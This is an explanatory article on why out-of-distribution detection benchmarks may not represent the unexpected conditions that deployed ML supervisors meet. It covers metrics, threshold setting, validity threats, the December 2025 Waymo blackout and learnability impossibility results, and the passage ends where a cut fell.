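# Why out-of-distribution detection benchmarks may not represent the unexpected conditions a deployed learning system meets

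## What is a supervisor, and how does a benchmark score it?

A supervisor is a software component that runs alongside a machine-learning model and decides for each input whether the rest of the system should use the model's answer. Engineers also call it a monitor, an input validator or a safety cage. It scores how doubtful or unfamiliar each input looks and rejects the input if the score is above a threshold. The system then falls back on something safer than the model. Research on the scoring is mostly called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means recognizing inputs that do not come from the distribution that produced the training data. Inputs from that distribution are called nominal, or in-distribution.

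A supervisor is needed because a neural network returns an output for any input. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) points out that a network that learned to steer from pictures of highways will also output a steering angle for a narrow city street. The angle doesn't indicate that the training data contained no such streets. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) treats the network as a component whose error rate may be very low but is never zero, so the surrounding software has to contain the errors.

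Researchers compare supervisors on benchmarks, which are sets of test inputs collected in advance. But supervisors are meant to catch mostly conditions that nobody foresaw, and these may look nothing like the test inputs.

### From score to fallback: a driving camera

SelfOracle, which Stocco and colleagues describe, supervises a network that steers a simulated car using images from a front camera. It uses an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. The autoencoder trains only on frames from normal driving, so it rebuilds frames from a sunny lap well and frames from a lap in heavy rain at night badly. The score is the reconstruction error d(x, x′), which is the squared difference between the original image x and its reconstruction x′, averaged over all pixels and colour channels.

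To turn the error into a decision, the developers collect the errors from normal driving and fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve suited to quantities that are always positive. They then choose an acceptable false alarm rate ε and set the threshold θ so that a share ε of the fitted distribution lies above it, or θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε), where F is the cumulative distribution. In one of their examples, the fitted distribution has shape 15 and rate 392, so the average error is about 0.038. An ε of 1% then gives a threshold of about 0.065.

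While the car is driving, SelfOracle averages the error over the last few frames so that one odd frame does not trigger an alarm. When the average exceeds θ, SelfOracle raises an alarm, and either the human driver takes over or an automatic procedure brings the car to a safe state. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), a paper on monitors for driving models that reason about their plans, still includes the 2019 tool among its baselines.

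The fallback depends on the system. Weiss and Tonella mention a car that switches on its warning lights and slowly stops, a diagnostic program that passes the image to a doctor, and a consumer service that asks the user for more information and tries again. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019) calls for a "safe track" with no machine learning in it, which engineers can certify by conventional methods. Every rejection has some drawback, even if it is only a delay, so nobody can simply set the threshold very low.

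### The main families of detectors

SelfOracle looks only at the camera image. Most other supervisors read something from the supervised network itself.

Softmax confidence is the earliest method and still the most cited, according to *SABRE* (2026), a paper on choosing among detectors. A classifier usually ends in a softmax layer, which converts its raw outputs (the logits) into one number between 0 and 1 for each class, and these numbers sum to 1. The score is one minus the largest of them. A clearly written 7 might get 0.98 for its class, and so a score of 0.02, while a stroke that could be a 1 or a 4 might get 0.50 and 0.45 for those classes, and so a score of 0.50. The method's weakness is that networks can give very high confidence to inputs unlike their training data. A common variant, the energy score, uses the logits directly.

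An ensemble consists of several networks of the same design, trained separately from different random starting values. The networks tend to agree on inputs where the training data determine the answer and disagree on others, so either their disagreement or their averaged confidence is used as the score. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, counts ensembles as OOD detectors because uncertainty that stems from missing knowledge should be highest on OOD inputs. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with less computation by running one network many times with random neurons switched off.

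Distance methods work in feature space, on the numbers that the network's inner layers compute from an image. The Mahalanobis detector describes each class by a centre and a spread shared by all classes, and measures how far a new input lies from the nearest centre in units of that spread. Nearest-neighbour detectors instead measure the distance to the closest training examples. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a large image dataset for OOD research, favours softmax and distance scores because they need neither retraining nor OOD examples, which practitioners often do not have.

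Autoencoders, as in SelfOracle, are the remaining large family of supervisors. They use no information from the supervised network, so they are easy to attach to any system, but they cannot detect when the network gets an ordinary-looking input wrong.

### What a benchmark contains

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) set out a typical design in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image classifiers. One of its set-ups uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, birds and trucks. The classifier trains on 50,000 of these photographs. The benchmark keeps 1,000 of the other 10,000 for tuning and uses the remaining 9,000 as the nominal test set.

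The OOD test inputs come from other public collections. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show single objects but of other kinds, form the "near" group. Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery form the "far" group, which differs from the nominal photographs in subject and in basic image statistics. The builders dropped 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the scenery because their content overlapped with the nominal classes.

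The supervisor scores every nominal and every OOD image, and the benchmark measures how well the scores separate the two groups. Many supervisors have settings that need tuning, and several earlier papers had tuned them on the test images, including the OOD ones. Zhang and colleagues hold out separate OOD images for tuning, from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes that do not appear in the test. This keeps the test images out of tuning, although the tuning images still share a source with one of the test sets.

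Benchmarks for driving are built the same way. Henriksson and colleagues train on about 7,600 simulated frames of a sunny highway, keep 788 more as the nominal test set, and use 787 foggy frames and 488 city frames as two out-of-distribution sets.

Fog and city streets differ from the training data in different ways, which the literature calls covariate shift and semantic shift. Covariate shift changes how inputs look, but their correct answers remain within the classes the model knows. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. In their notation, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Semantic shift introduces inputs whose correct answers are outside the known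 classes, as when a sign reader built for the European market encounters a Chinese sign with no European counterpart.

Benchmarks differ on what a supervisor should do with covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues argue that a blurry dog is still a dog, and in the part of their benchmark that includes such images, they count them as nominal, so rejecting one is an error. Henriksson and colleagues treat a foggy highway as an outlier that the supervisor should reject. Both choices are defensible. If a classifier can classify blurred images correctly, a supervisor that rejects them discards useful answers, whereas a lane-keeping network that has never trained on fog may well need to be stopped. But the same supervisor will score well under one rule and poorly under the other.

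### Setting the threshold

For most yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an email is spam, developers choose the threshold that best balances the two kinds of error on labelled examples. They often measure that balance with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged emails that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that gets flagged). Computing it requires a representative sample of what the filter should catch.

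Weiss and Tonella note that when developers set a supervisor's threshold, the inputs it should reject are either unknown or, where some are known, not representative of the rest. Developers do have plenty of nominal data. So they choose a tolerable false alarm rate ε, score nominal validation data, and set the threshold where the supervisor would reject a share ε of the inputs that should pass. They can find this threshold by fitting a gamma curve to the scores, as SelfOracle does, or by simply sorting the scores.

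This procedure controls the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed OOD inputs. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) applied ODIN, a refinement of softmax confidence, to a CIFAR-10 classifier and set the threshold to flag 5% of nominal images. ODIN then missed 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, 11.4% of those from LSUN (another image collection) and 50.9% of the house numbers. They also object that benchmark results often use a different threshold for each OOD set, whereas a deployed system has only one.

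The false alarm rate also stays near its target only while conditions are nominal. One version of SelfOracle, with a target of 5%, raised false alarms in 4.2% of normal driving windows. When Stocco and colleagues added rain, fog, snow or darkness to the simulation, it raised false alarms in 13.4% of the windows that did not lead up to a crash or a departure from the road.

The calibration data also need to be nominal. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) presents a robot monitor that keeps adjusting its alarm threshold after deployment, using only successful runs. In one set of tasks, it flagged 94% of failing runs, with a false alarm rate of 8.2%. Adjusting the threshold on all runs, including failures, cut the false alarm rate to 0.5%, but the monitor then flagged only 29% of failing runs. Failed runs tend to have high scores, so treating them as normal raises the threshold.

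### The metrics on fifteen inputs

A small example shows what the usual metrics count. Ten nominal inputs have the scores 1 through 10, and five OOD inputs have the scores 4.5, 8.5, 11, 12 and 13. The supervisor rejects every input with a score of 10 or more.

The supervisor then rejects one of the ten nominal inputs, a false alarm rate of 10%. It rejects three of the five OOD inputs (11, 12 and 13), a detection rate, or recall, of 60%. Three of its four rejections are correct, so its precision is 75%. Precision depends heavily on how rare OOD inputs are. With 1,000 nominal inputs instead of ten and the same spread of scores, the supervisor would reject 100 nominal inputs and the same three OOD inputs. Precision would drop to about 3%, while the false alarm rate and the detection rate would not change.

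AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random nominal one, with ties counting half. The example has 5 OOD inputs and 10 nominal ones, which makes 50 pairs to compare. The OOD input at 4.5 scores higher than four nominal inputs, the one at 8.5 scores higher than eight, and the other three score higher than all ten. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in 4 + 8 + 30 = 42 pairs, so the AUROC is 42/50 = 0.84. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and the maximum of 1 means that every OOD input scores higher than every nominal one.

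AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the gaps between them. If the three highest OOD scores were 110, 120 and 130, the AUROC would still be 0.84. In Henriksson and colleagues' tests with highway frames, an autoencoder reached a perfect AUROC of 1 against fog and against city streets, although a plot of the scores showed that the city frames were the harder case. To account for these gaps, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose an additional metric, AUTC, which averages the two error rates over all thresholds and so improves as the gap widens. A wide gap matters in practice because a slightly misplaced threshold then causes few extra errors.

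FPR@95 measures performance at one point on the curve. In the OOD literature, it usually means the share of OOD inputs that the supervisor accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of nominal inputs, so lower is better. With ten nominal inputs, no threshold can accept exactly 95%, but a threshold that accepts nine or all ten of them accepts the same two of the five OOD inputs, so FPR@95 is 40%.

Papers differ, however, on which class they call positive, and this changes the meaning of FPR@95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate). *In or Out?* (2023), a study of ImageNet benchmarks, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) count nominal inputs as positive, which gives the meaning above. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of nominal inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. In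 the example, the supervisor must then catch all five OOD inputs, which requires a threshold of 4.5. At that threshold it also flags six of the ten nominal inputs, those with scores from 5 to 10, so FPR@95 is 60%, compared with 40% under the first definition.

*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found that papers citing one another switch between the two conventions for which inputs count as positive without saying so. Even Weiss and Tonella, who call error-causing inputs positive, call them negative in their paragraph on thresholds. Swapping the classes leaves AUROC unchanged if the direction of the score is also reversed, but the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), another common summary, changes even then.

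### Scoring the model and the supervisor together

All these metrics measure how well the supervisor sorts inputs, but an operator cares about how often the system gives an answer and how often that answer is right.

The acceptance rate is the share of all inputs that the supervisor accepts. Supervised accuracy is the model's accuracy on only those inputs, since the system never uses its answers to the others. In the example, the supervisor accepts nine nominal and two OOD inputs, so the acceptance rate is 11/15, or 73%. Suppose the model is wrong on all five OOD inputs and on one nominal input, the one with score 7. Without the supervisor, the model is right on 9 of 15 inputs, or 60%. With the supervisor, it is right on 8 of the 11 accepted inputs, which is also 73%.

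Either number is easy to push up at the expense of the other. A supervisor that accepts almost nothing can show excellent supervised accuracy. Weiss and Tonella therefore combine them in the S1 score, their harmonic mean. For a classifier with supervised accuracy A and acceptance rate Δ,

S1 = 2 / (1/A + 1/Δ) = 2AΔ / (A + Δ).

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two parts, so S1 is high only when both parts are high. In the example, S1 is 0.73. For models that predict quantities, such as steering angles, S1 uses a measure of prediction quality, rescaled to 0–1, instead of accuracy.

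The paper's results on handwritten digits show the trade-off between accepting more inputs and being right on those accepted. On corrupted digits, a plain classifier without a supervisor was right 76% of the time. With softmax confidence and a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms on nominal data, the system accepted 82% of the corrupted digits and was right on 85% of those, for an S1 of 0.83. At 10% false alarms, it accepted only 49% but was right on 96% of those, and S1 fell to 0.65. S1 is therefore higher at the looser setting, where 15% of the accepted answers are wrong instead of 4%. That ranking may suit a photo album but would be a strange one to use for a car. A weighted version, Sβ, lets developers change how much the acceptance rate counts relative to accuracy on accepted inputs.

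Henriksson and colleagues had earlier plotted the same trade-off as a risk–coverage curve, where coverage is the acceptance rate and risk is the error rate on accepted inputs. Their classifier reached 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They then mixed in an equal number of Tiny ImageNet pictures and counted every answer to those as wrong. Softmax confidence separated the two sets with a seemingly respectable AUROC of 0.857, but the system could accept only about 23% of the mixed inputs if it was to match its original accuracy.

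The experimenters chose the half-and-half mixture, and joint metrics depend on its proportions. If the fifteen-input example had ten times as many nominal inputs, with the same spread of scores and errors, and still five OOD inputs, S1 would rise from 0.73 to 0.87 with no change to the model, the supervisor or the threshold.

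## Why can unexpected conditions not be put into a test set in advance?

Benchmark builders can change the proportions of a test set, but they cannot deliberately add a condition that nobody has thought of. Weiss and Tonella used ordinary test images with artificial corruptions as their out-of-distribution inputs, and they concede that these may not represent what a system meets in practice. They consider the problem unavoidable, because "unexpected conditions occurring exclusively in practice cannot be by definition simulated ahead of time".

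Their results depended heavily on the corruptions chosen. The accuracy of a plain classifier fell from 97% to 76% on handwritten digits and from 74% to 50% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It stayed at 82% on CIFAR-10 and fell only from 79% to 78% on traffic signs. On these last two tasks, the out-of-distribution images were hardly more difficult than the ordinary ones, so a developer can learn little from them about how a supervisor copes with a condition that does cause errors.

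### The argument and its premises

A condition is unexpected if the developers neither trained for it nor thought to test it. Someone must think of a condition before simulating it, so a simulated condition is not unexpected, at least to the person who simulated it.

The second premise is true of deliberate simulation but not of every way to fill a test set. A fleet of cars that records everything in front of its cameras will record things nobody anticipated, and a program that generates road scenes at random may produce some too. A test set can therefore contain an unforeseen condition by accident, but developers cannot count on it. If a condition occurs on one drive in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 recorded drives has about a 10% chance of including it. A condition that first arises after the recording, such as a new type of road sign, cannot be in the sample.

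Once someone notices a condition in recorded data, it is no longer unexpected. The car safety standard ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), meaning hazards that arise without a malfunction. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether anyone knew of them beforehand, as *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, developers then verify the system against the known hazardous scenarios before searching for unknown ones. They add any they find to the known scenarios, and can only estimate how likely the car is to encounter one of the rest. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) still lists unknown scenarios among the challenges for automated driving.

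Whether a condition is unexpected depends on whose knowledge we mean, and at what time. A supervisor's data may lack a condition that its testers know well. When Henriksson and colleagues showed foggy frames to an autoencoder trained on sunny ones, the fog was new to the autoencoder, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. The definition allows this kind of staging. How well such withheld conditions represent real surprises has to be tested empirically. One reason for doubt is that people who know fog is coming may choose a score that happens to react to low contrast.

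The argument also concerns only test sets, so it does not show that a supervisor will miss an unforeseen condition. Impossibility theorems, which rest on different reasoning, address whether any detector can come with a guarantee.

### What a test score can support

Tests on known conditions remain informative. A supervisor that misses half the foggy frames in a test has a fault that will matter whenever there is fog. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out how far such a result reaches. A test score is a sound estimate of performance on new data if the test data are independent of the model, if they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and if there are enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice. But the estimate applies to that distribution, and any wider conclusion needs further assumptions. They write this as

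M ∧ A → I,

where M is the measurement, A the assumptions and I the inference that someone wants to draw. Researchers should state A, collect evidence for and against it, and narrow I where the evidence is weak.

Suppose a supervisor catches 95% of simulated foggy frames. A developer can infer that it will catch about 95% of further frames from the same simulator by assuming only that they are sampled in the same way. Inferring that it will catch most real fog also requires assuming that real fog affects the supervisor's scores much as simulated fog does, which the developer can test with some footage from a foggy morning. Inferring that it will catch most unexpected conditions requires assuming that those conditions also affect the scores as fog does. Past surprises may offer some indirect support for that assumption, but nobody can check it directly before the conditions occur.

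Research on large AI models faces a similar problem, because these models are too expensive to train repeatedly and researchers experiment on small ones instead. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out that some behaviours emerge only above a certain size, so by definition nobody can study them on smaller models. Small models can still be informative. In one case the paper cites, developers accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But establishing that a prediction will hold at full scale also requires experiments on larger models.

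### Internal, external or construct validity

Weiss and Tonella classify their unrepresentative inputs as a threat to "internal validity". The label matters because different threats to validity need different remedies. In the definitions König and colleagues adapt from the social sciences, internal validity means that a measured effect is causal, and external validity means that the finding carries over to the setting of interest. Construct validity means that what researchers manipulated and measured reflects the concepts in their question.

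On the corrupted digits, accuracy rose from 76% to 96% when a supervisor rejected doubtful inputs. The supervisor clearly caused this rise, since the classifier and the images were the same with and without it. The result therefore has internal validity, even if no real digit ever looks like the corrupted ones. But unrepresentative test inputs directly weaken its external validity, which concerns whether a supervisor would bring a similar gain on the images that a deployed digit reader receives.

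Construct validity matters when a paper presents its score as a measure of the ability to detect the unexpected. Sjøberg and Bergersen (2023), in *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity*, use the term "underrepresentation" for a set of indicators too narrow to cover the important aspects of a concept. Corrupted versions of familiar pictures are too narrow to measure the ability to detect the unexpected because they contain no unfamiliar objects.

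Sjøberg and Bergersen also say that, in borderline cases, the choice of study material belongs under external validity unless the material is itself a concept in the research question. Weiss and Tonella mainly ask how effective supervisors are at increasing a model's performance. Their question does not mention unexpected conditions, so external validity is the better label for their study. Construct validity would fit better for a paper that claims to measure novelty detection.

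Such mix-ups are common in software engineering. Sjøberg and Bergersen examined 83 articles from five leading journals, all reporting experiments with human participants, and divided their discussions of construct validity into 310 segments. About three-fifths of the segments were about something other than construct validity, most often internal validity.

Researchers can reduce threats to internal validity within the experiment. Weiss and Tonella did this for their supervisors' settings by measuring how much the results changed when the settings did. Running the same experiment again would not make the corruptions more like the conditions of use. That requires evidence from the system's actual surroundings, and in their last guideline Weiss and Tonella tell developers to monitor, evaluate and adapt the supervisor repeatedly. They add that no study can fully generalize to untested conditions.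 This is hard to reconcile with their first guideline, which recommends a supervisor because "it is always effective", since their experiments support that claim only for the datasets they tried.

### No population to sample from

The normal way to fix an unrepresentative test set is to sample better. A random sample requires a population and a way to give each member a known chance of selection. Developers can often meet these requirements for nominal data by holding back a random part of what their cameras recorded. For out-of-distribution inputs, the population is everything else that might ever appear in front of the camera. No list of these things exists, and nobody knows how often each would appear.

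*In or Out?* introduces NINCO, a collection of images that show none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein looked for varied and difficult categories rather than choosing them at random, because they say there is "no way to randomly sample" the concepts that might occur at test time. This is sensible, but it does not show how common anything like those categories will be once a system is deployed.

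It also makes the usual margins of error misleading. NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 categories. If a supervisor rejected 80% of them, the textbook formula for a 95% margin of error would give

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 5,879) ≈ 0.01,

or about one percentage point. At best, this margin accounts for the luck of drawing these particular images from the 64 categories. It does not account for the choice of categories. Another thousand photographs in each would shrink the margin to about a third of a point, and the developers would still know nothing about a 65th category.

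### How the mix changes the detection rate

A supervisor's overall detection rate is a weighted average of its rates for the separate conditions:

D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Here d₁ is the detection rate for the first condition and w₁ is that condition's share of all the inputs the supervisor should reject.

Suppose a supervisor catches 95% of the inputs from condition A and 20% of those from condition B. On a benchmark where 80% of the inputs come from A and 20% from B, it catches 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%. If 10% of the inputs in deployment come from A and 90% from B, it catches 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 20% = 27.5%.

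If a benchmark contains every condition, researchers can publish the rate for each one, and an operator who knows how often each condition occurs locally can compute the average rate for that deployment. The operator can't include a condition that the benchmark lacks in this average, because there is no published rate for it.

What remains is a pair of bounds. Let p be the share of deployed cases that come from conditions absent from the benchmark, and r the detection rate on the rest. The supervisor catches (1 − p)r of all cases among the familiar conditions. Among the absent ones it may catch none or all, so the true rate lies somewhere between

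(1 − p)r and (1 − p)r + p.

With p = 0.3 and r = 0.8, the share of cases caught is between 56% and 86%. The gap between the bounds is always p, however many images the benchmark contains. To be sure of catching at least 70% of cases with r = 0.8, an operator would need p to be at most 12.5%.

This calculation understates the uncertainty because it treats r as known. If 30% of cases come from absent conditions and the rest are an unknown mix of A and B, r can be anything from 20% to 95%. The true rate can then be as low as 0.7 × 20% = 14% or as high as 0.7 × 95% + 30% = 96.5%. Operators do not know p either, since it is the share of cases that nobody foresaw.

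There is some reason to expect p to be large. When developers learn of a condition that causes errors, they usually try to train the model to handle it, so that the supervisor no longer has to catch it. For example, a system might meet 100 cases a month that need rejecting, 70 from known conditions and 30 from unforeseen ones. If the developers retrain the model to handle 50 of the known cases correctly, 20 known and 30 unforeseen cases still need rejecting, so p rises from 0.3 to 0.6. If the supervisor still catches 80% of the remaining known cases, the bounds widen to 32% and 92%. The retraining makes the system as a whole safer, but it also makes the benchmark a much less precise measure of what the supervisor contributes.

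### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Even a benchmark that included every individual condition could leave out how many of them occur together and how many machines meet them at once. Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections and in the middle of them.

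Waymo had prepared for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but a car may request confirmation from a remote worker when it is uncertain whether it can go. This check acts as a supervisor with a human fallback. Waymo had introduced it early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages. During this outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections.

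The number of requests caused the trouble. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that the first signals went dark at about noon and that there were no notable problems for several hours. At around 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual volume and replies slowed. The cars were designed to wait for an answer, so some stood still at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The company notes that not all of these stops involved dark signals, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

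As an invented example of how such a backlog forms, suppose remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute. If 18 arrive each minute, nobody waits long. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute, so after 55 minutes 275 cars are waiting, and the last will wait almost 14 minutes. The backlog forms even though the cars recognize dark signals as well as before, and every request may be reasonable.

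A benchmark of dark intersections would not have revealed this, because it scores one input at a time and does not measure what happens after the supervisor rejects an input. In San Francisco, the rejections came in a cluster and competed for the same people. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars, and he thought Waymo should have suspended the service sooner.

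*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the outage, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency warns that its records are incomplete and that it is hard to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the outage.

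Waymo and the city disagree about whether anyone could have foreseen the event. Waymo called the combination of circumstances a "novel challenge". SFMTA replied that widespread power cuts and earthquakes will happen whatever companies call them, and asked the regulator to make companies plan for them and rehearse with the emergency services. The city has a good case, since its own planners had been preparing for a major earthquake for years. The only conditions a test set must by definition lack are those nobody has thought of, and developers can reduce their number by asking people outside the company. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden jumps in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to tell its cars that a whole region has lost power.

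## Can any detector be guaranteed to catch what it has never seen?

A supervisor may well reject a condition that no test set contained. Learning theory addresses whether anyone can guarantee this in advance. It is the branch of mathematics that studies how much data an algorithm needs to give reliable answers on new inputs. Its standard guarantees assume training examples of every class, but an OOD detector usually trains on nominal examples alone. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, trace the difficulty to a remark by Leslie Valiant, a founder of the theory. Valiant was willing to discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed, but added that "we may prefer not discussing the distribution of the attributes of non-elephants".

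### What would count as a guarantee

This section uses the definitions from *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025). A domain is a pair of distributions, one that produces the nominal inputs and one that produces the OOD inputs. A domain space is the set of all domains that the developers consider possible. The learning algorithm is given the domain space but not the actual domain, and its training examples come only from the nominal distribution.

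In use, a share α of the inputs is OOD. The detector's risk is the probability that it wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects an input:

risk = (1 − α) × (false alarm rate) + α × (share of OOD inputs accepted)

In the earlier example with fifteen inputs, a third were OOD, the false alarm rate was 10% and the supervisor accepted 40% of the OOD inputs. The risk was therefore 2/3 × 10% + 1/3 × 40% = 20%, or three wrong decisions in fifteen. A detector that accepts everything has a risk of α, so any useful detector must have a risk below α.

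Suppose a developer wants at least a 99% probability that the risk is within 5 percentage points of the lowest achievable. OOD detection is uniformly learnable if, for any such pair of targets, some fixed number of training examples is enough in every domain of the space. It is non-uniformly learnable if the number may also depend on the domain. The algorithm then always stops eventually and meets the targets, but nobody can say beforehand how much data it will need.

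### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose there are ten kinds of road scene, numbered 1 to 10. One kind is OOD, and the other nine are nominal and equally common. The training sample has four scenes, of kinds 2, 3, 5 and 9.

In world A the OOD kind is 4, and in world B it is 7. The sample is equally probable in both worlds, so it can't be used to tell which one is real. A detector trained on it gives the same answers in both. But it should reject kind 4 and accept kind 7 in world A, and do the opposite in world B, so whatever it does with these two kinds, it is wrong in at least one world.

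Six worlds fit this sample, each with a different unseen kind as the OOD one. If they are equally likely, a detector that accepts all six unseen kinds has a risk of α, because it misses every OOD input. A detector that rejects all six raises false alarms on five of the nine nominal kinds, for a risk of (1 − α) × 5/9. Accepting some and rejecting others gives an average risk in between. If 10% of inputs are OOD, accepting all six has a risk of 10% and rejecting them has a risk of 50%, so the best policy is to accept everything, as if there were no supervisor. If half are OOD, the risks are 50% and 28%, so the best policy is to reject every unseen kind.

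If developers know there are only ten kinds of scene, more data would settle the matter, since after nine kinds have appeared the tenth must be the OOD one. If they don't know this, and the domain space also includes worlds with a thousand kinds, a million kinds and so on, no fixed number of examples is enough for all of them. Garov and Chaudhuri use a similar construction on the whole numbers to rule out uniform learnability. Non-uniform learning is still possible in this example. The detector accepts only kinds it has seen, so it never misses an OOD input, and the developers collect data until few new nominal scenes are of an unseen kind.

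### The impossibility theorems

Garov and Chaudhuri generalize the argument in their No Free Lunch theorem. A domain space shatters a set of inputs if, however someone divides the set in two, some domain makes one part nominal and the other part OOD. The theorem applies when the space shatters sets of unlimited size (its VC dimension is infinite) and restricts only which inputs can occur, not how often. Then, for any algorithm with a fixed number of training examples, the worst-case expected risk is at least

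min{α, (1 − α)/2}.

The proof randomly divides 3N shattered inputs into 2N nominal and N OOD inputs. A training sample of N examples reveals at most half of the nominal inputs, and nothing distinguishes the rest from the OOD ones. If α is the fraction of inputs that are OOD, rejecting all unseen inputs gives an error of at least (1 − α)/2, and accepting them gives an error of α. When α is less than a third, the smaller of the two is α, so no algorithm can be guaranteed to do better in every domain than having no supervisor at all.

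Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, had already proved that if every domain is possible, OOD detection is not learnable with any non-trivial family of detectors. The obstacle is overlap between the in-distribution and OOD data. When both distributions can produce the same blurred picture, the best answer depends on α, which the training data contain no information about. The paper also proves that, even without overlap, OOD detection is not learnable with families that have a finite VC dimension and can accept unlimited numbers of different inputs. Similar results hold for AUROC, so the problem isn't just choosing the threshold.

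For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues find that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so about 10^7,398 pictures are possible. But by the 3N argument, an algorithm with no further assumptions would need training examples numbering more than a third of that total. They conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm".

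*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) restates a related 2021 proof about detectors that reduce each input to one score. If many inputs share a score, some other distribution produces exactly the same spread of scores as the nominal data. For SelfOracle, one could construct such a distribution by keeping only one image for each value of the reconstruction error. Those images may all be ordinary nominal ones, so the proof does not necessarily mean that SelfOracle would miss unusual images.

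### Disjoint supports are not enough

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs it can produce. Overlap between the nominal and OOD supports causes problems for detection, but Garov and Chaudhuri prove that assuming the supports are disjoint is not enough to make OOD detection even non-uniformly learnable.

Their proof uses numbers between 0 and 1. In one domain, nominal inputs are spread evenly over the whole interval. In others, the nominal distribution leaves out a tiny gap, and every OOD input is the same point inside that gap. If the gap is a millionth of the interval, a sample of 10,000 numbers from the full interval has a 99% chance of containing none from the gap. When that happens, the detector can't determine whether the gap exists.

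Suppose the detector's expected risk is at most λ in every domain. In a domain with a gap, accepting the OOD point costs α, so the detector may accept that point with a probability of at most about λ/α. The gap could be anywhere, so the same limit applies to every point. In the domain without a gap, the detector must therefore reject at least a share 1 − λ/α of nominal inputs on average, which gives

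λ ≥ (1 − α)(1 − λ/α), and hence λ ≥ α(1 − α).

With α = 10%, the risk is at least 9% in some domain, compared with 10% for accepting everything.

The domain space in this proof has a VC dimension of only 1. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension guarantees learnability. Ben-David and colleagues found that a finite VC dimension is also not enough, even for non-uniform learning, when an algorithm learns a class from positive examples only and must choose its answer from a given family of rules.

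### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

Garov and Chaudhuri also identify assumptions under which detection is learnable. The table gives their results for inputs described by two or more numbers.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports separated by a known distance | Yes | If the nominal support also has a known maximum width |
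| Disjoint supports, and one of the two densities is smooth to a known degree | Yes | If the nominal support also has a known maximum width |
| Disjoint supports, convex nominal support | No | No |
| Disjoint supports, convex nominal support, nominal distribution has a density | Yes | No, even with a known maximum width |

If the supports of the nominal and OOD distributions are a known distance τ apart, the detector can accept everything within τ of a training example, which makes it essentially a nearest-neighbour detector. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the sample grows. For images, the assumption means that no OOD picture comes within τ of a nominal one. That is plausible when one set contains photographs of animals and the other contains scans of handwritten digits, but less so for two road signs that differ in one small symbol. Similarly, the requests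 "cancel my card" and "cancel my order" differ by one word, and a banking assistant may have trained on only one of them.

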